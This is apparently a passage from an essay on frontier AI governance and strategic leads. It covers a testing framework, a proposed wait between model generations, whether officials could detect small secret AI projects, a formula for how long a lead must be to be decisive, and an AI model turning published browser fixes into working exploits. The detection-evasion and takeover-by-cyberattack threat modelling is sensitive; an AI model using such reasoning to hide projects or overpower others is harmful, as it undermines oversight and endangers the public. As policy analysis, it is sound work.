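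A model's release date triggers the framework for early access, so the framework doesn't cover a company that never releases its model. Outsiders also know little about how the framework works. In early November the administration was refusing to disclose information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

Amodei's proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) would cover laboratories' internal use of their models. He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would let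 the largest companies shape the rules to suit themselves.

The wait would limit the software feedback loop to at most four to six steps a year, even if training and testing took no time. If every developer had to wait, the leader's advantage would shrink during its own wait and grow back when its rivals reached the same point and had to wait too. But a rival outside the law's reach, or hidden from its enforcers, would gain two to three months at every step, so a one-year lead would disappear after four to six steps.

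### Would officials notice?

Both the June order and Amodei's proposal depend on the government knowing which developers to watch. This is easy with Google, which can't hide its data centres, but much harder if the important advance needs little hardware. Steven Byrnes guesses that brain-like AI would take about 2 × 10^22 operations to train. A rule that covers only training runs above 10^26 operations would miss it, because that threshold is 5,000 times higher. Power use wouldn't reveal a project running on ten H100s either, since they use about 7 kilowatts, roughly as much as three electric kettles.

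Officials might also learn of a secret project from an employee or from profits that the owner couldn't explain. But even High-Flyer's 10,000 chips attracted little attention for about two years, so a careful owner could probably keep a small project secret until its system did something that no known system could do.

Ryan Greenblatt and Paul Christiano expect that an inefficient version of the method would come first and need a large cluster. If so, secrecy would be much harder, because the owner would have to buy or rent thousands of chips, probably from a company that also builds AI, and officials could learn of the deal from the seller.

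The amount of hardware a method needs also affects how quickly others could copy it after detecting it. A method that needed only ten chips would be the hardest kind to notice, but a government that understood it could train its own system within weeks, without seizing anything. If the lead depended on an enormous data centre, the government would have to take over the data centre or spend years building another.

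### How large a lead would be decisive

People who debate how long a lead must be to overpower rivals often have different contests in mind. One may depend on software, another on factories and armies. If whatever decides the contest doubles every D years for both sides, and both follow the same path, the leader needs this lead to have K times as much of it:

lead needed = D × log₂ K

This is the earlier formula for turning a ratio into time, with a doubling time in place of the yearly growth rate. Nobody knows how large K must be. Here are the results for two guesses:

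| Growth of whatever decides the contest | Lead for a 10-fold advantage | Lead for a 100-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 25 years, like world output today | 83 years | 166 years |
| Doubles every year, like a very fast industrial boom | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| Grows 20-fold a year, the illustrative rate for effective compute | 9 months | 18 months |
| Doubles every week, in a runaway software loop | 3.3 weeks | 6.6 weeks |

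Someone who expects a runaway loop and thinks better software is enough to win can reasonably worry about a one-month lead, while someone who thinks wars depend on large numbers of drones and missiles will worry only about a lead of several years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's example of a developer at level 30 facing rivals at level 15 fits the second view. Today's leads are weeks to months long, so they would be decisive only if AI progress became far faster.

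The United States had nuclear weapons for four years before the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Even that long a lead in the most powerful weapon ever made didn't let it overpower its rival. The United States had only a few bombs at first, and its leaders had political and moral reasons not to use them in a surprise attack. An AI system might help its owner produce weapons faster, but an owner with a decisive advantage could still decide not to use it.

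A private owner would need a longer lead than a state, because it would start with no army. If a rival state began with 1,000 times as many weapons and built no more, the owner would still need about 13 doublings to have ten times as many as the state. At one doubling a year, that would take about 13 years, and the state would surely notice the factories in that time.

Cyberattacks are a more plausible route for a private owner, because software can spread through machines that other people have already built. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A leader with much better software might do far more damage in days. But GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model and was six or seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity, so rivals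 with older models could also attack the leader's computers.
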